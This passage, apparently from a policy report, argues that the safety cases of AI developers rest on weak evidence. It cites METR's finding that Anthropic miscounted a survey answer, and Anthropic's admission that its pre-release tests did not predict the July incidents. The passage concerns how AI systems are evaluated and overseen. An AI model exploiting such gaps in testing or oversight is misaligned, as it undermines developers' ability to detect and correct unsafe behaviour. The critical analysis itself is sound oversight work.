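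The evidence is much weaker. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, but seven weeks is little time to make them that rigorous. The September guidelines also cover only training, so a case that follows them does not show that a model is safe to deploy.

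An outside review points to the same weakness. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that speed up AI research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It recommended a larger survey and measurements that give earlier warning. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release tests did not predict the July incidents.

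These documents therefore have the form of a safety case, but the name suggests stronger evidence than developers have. The size of this gap varies from claim to claim. A test could disprove the claim that no training machine can reach the internet, but a rating of "very low" risk is harder to disprove because it has no threshold for how many incidents, or how serious, would show it was wrong.
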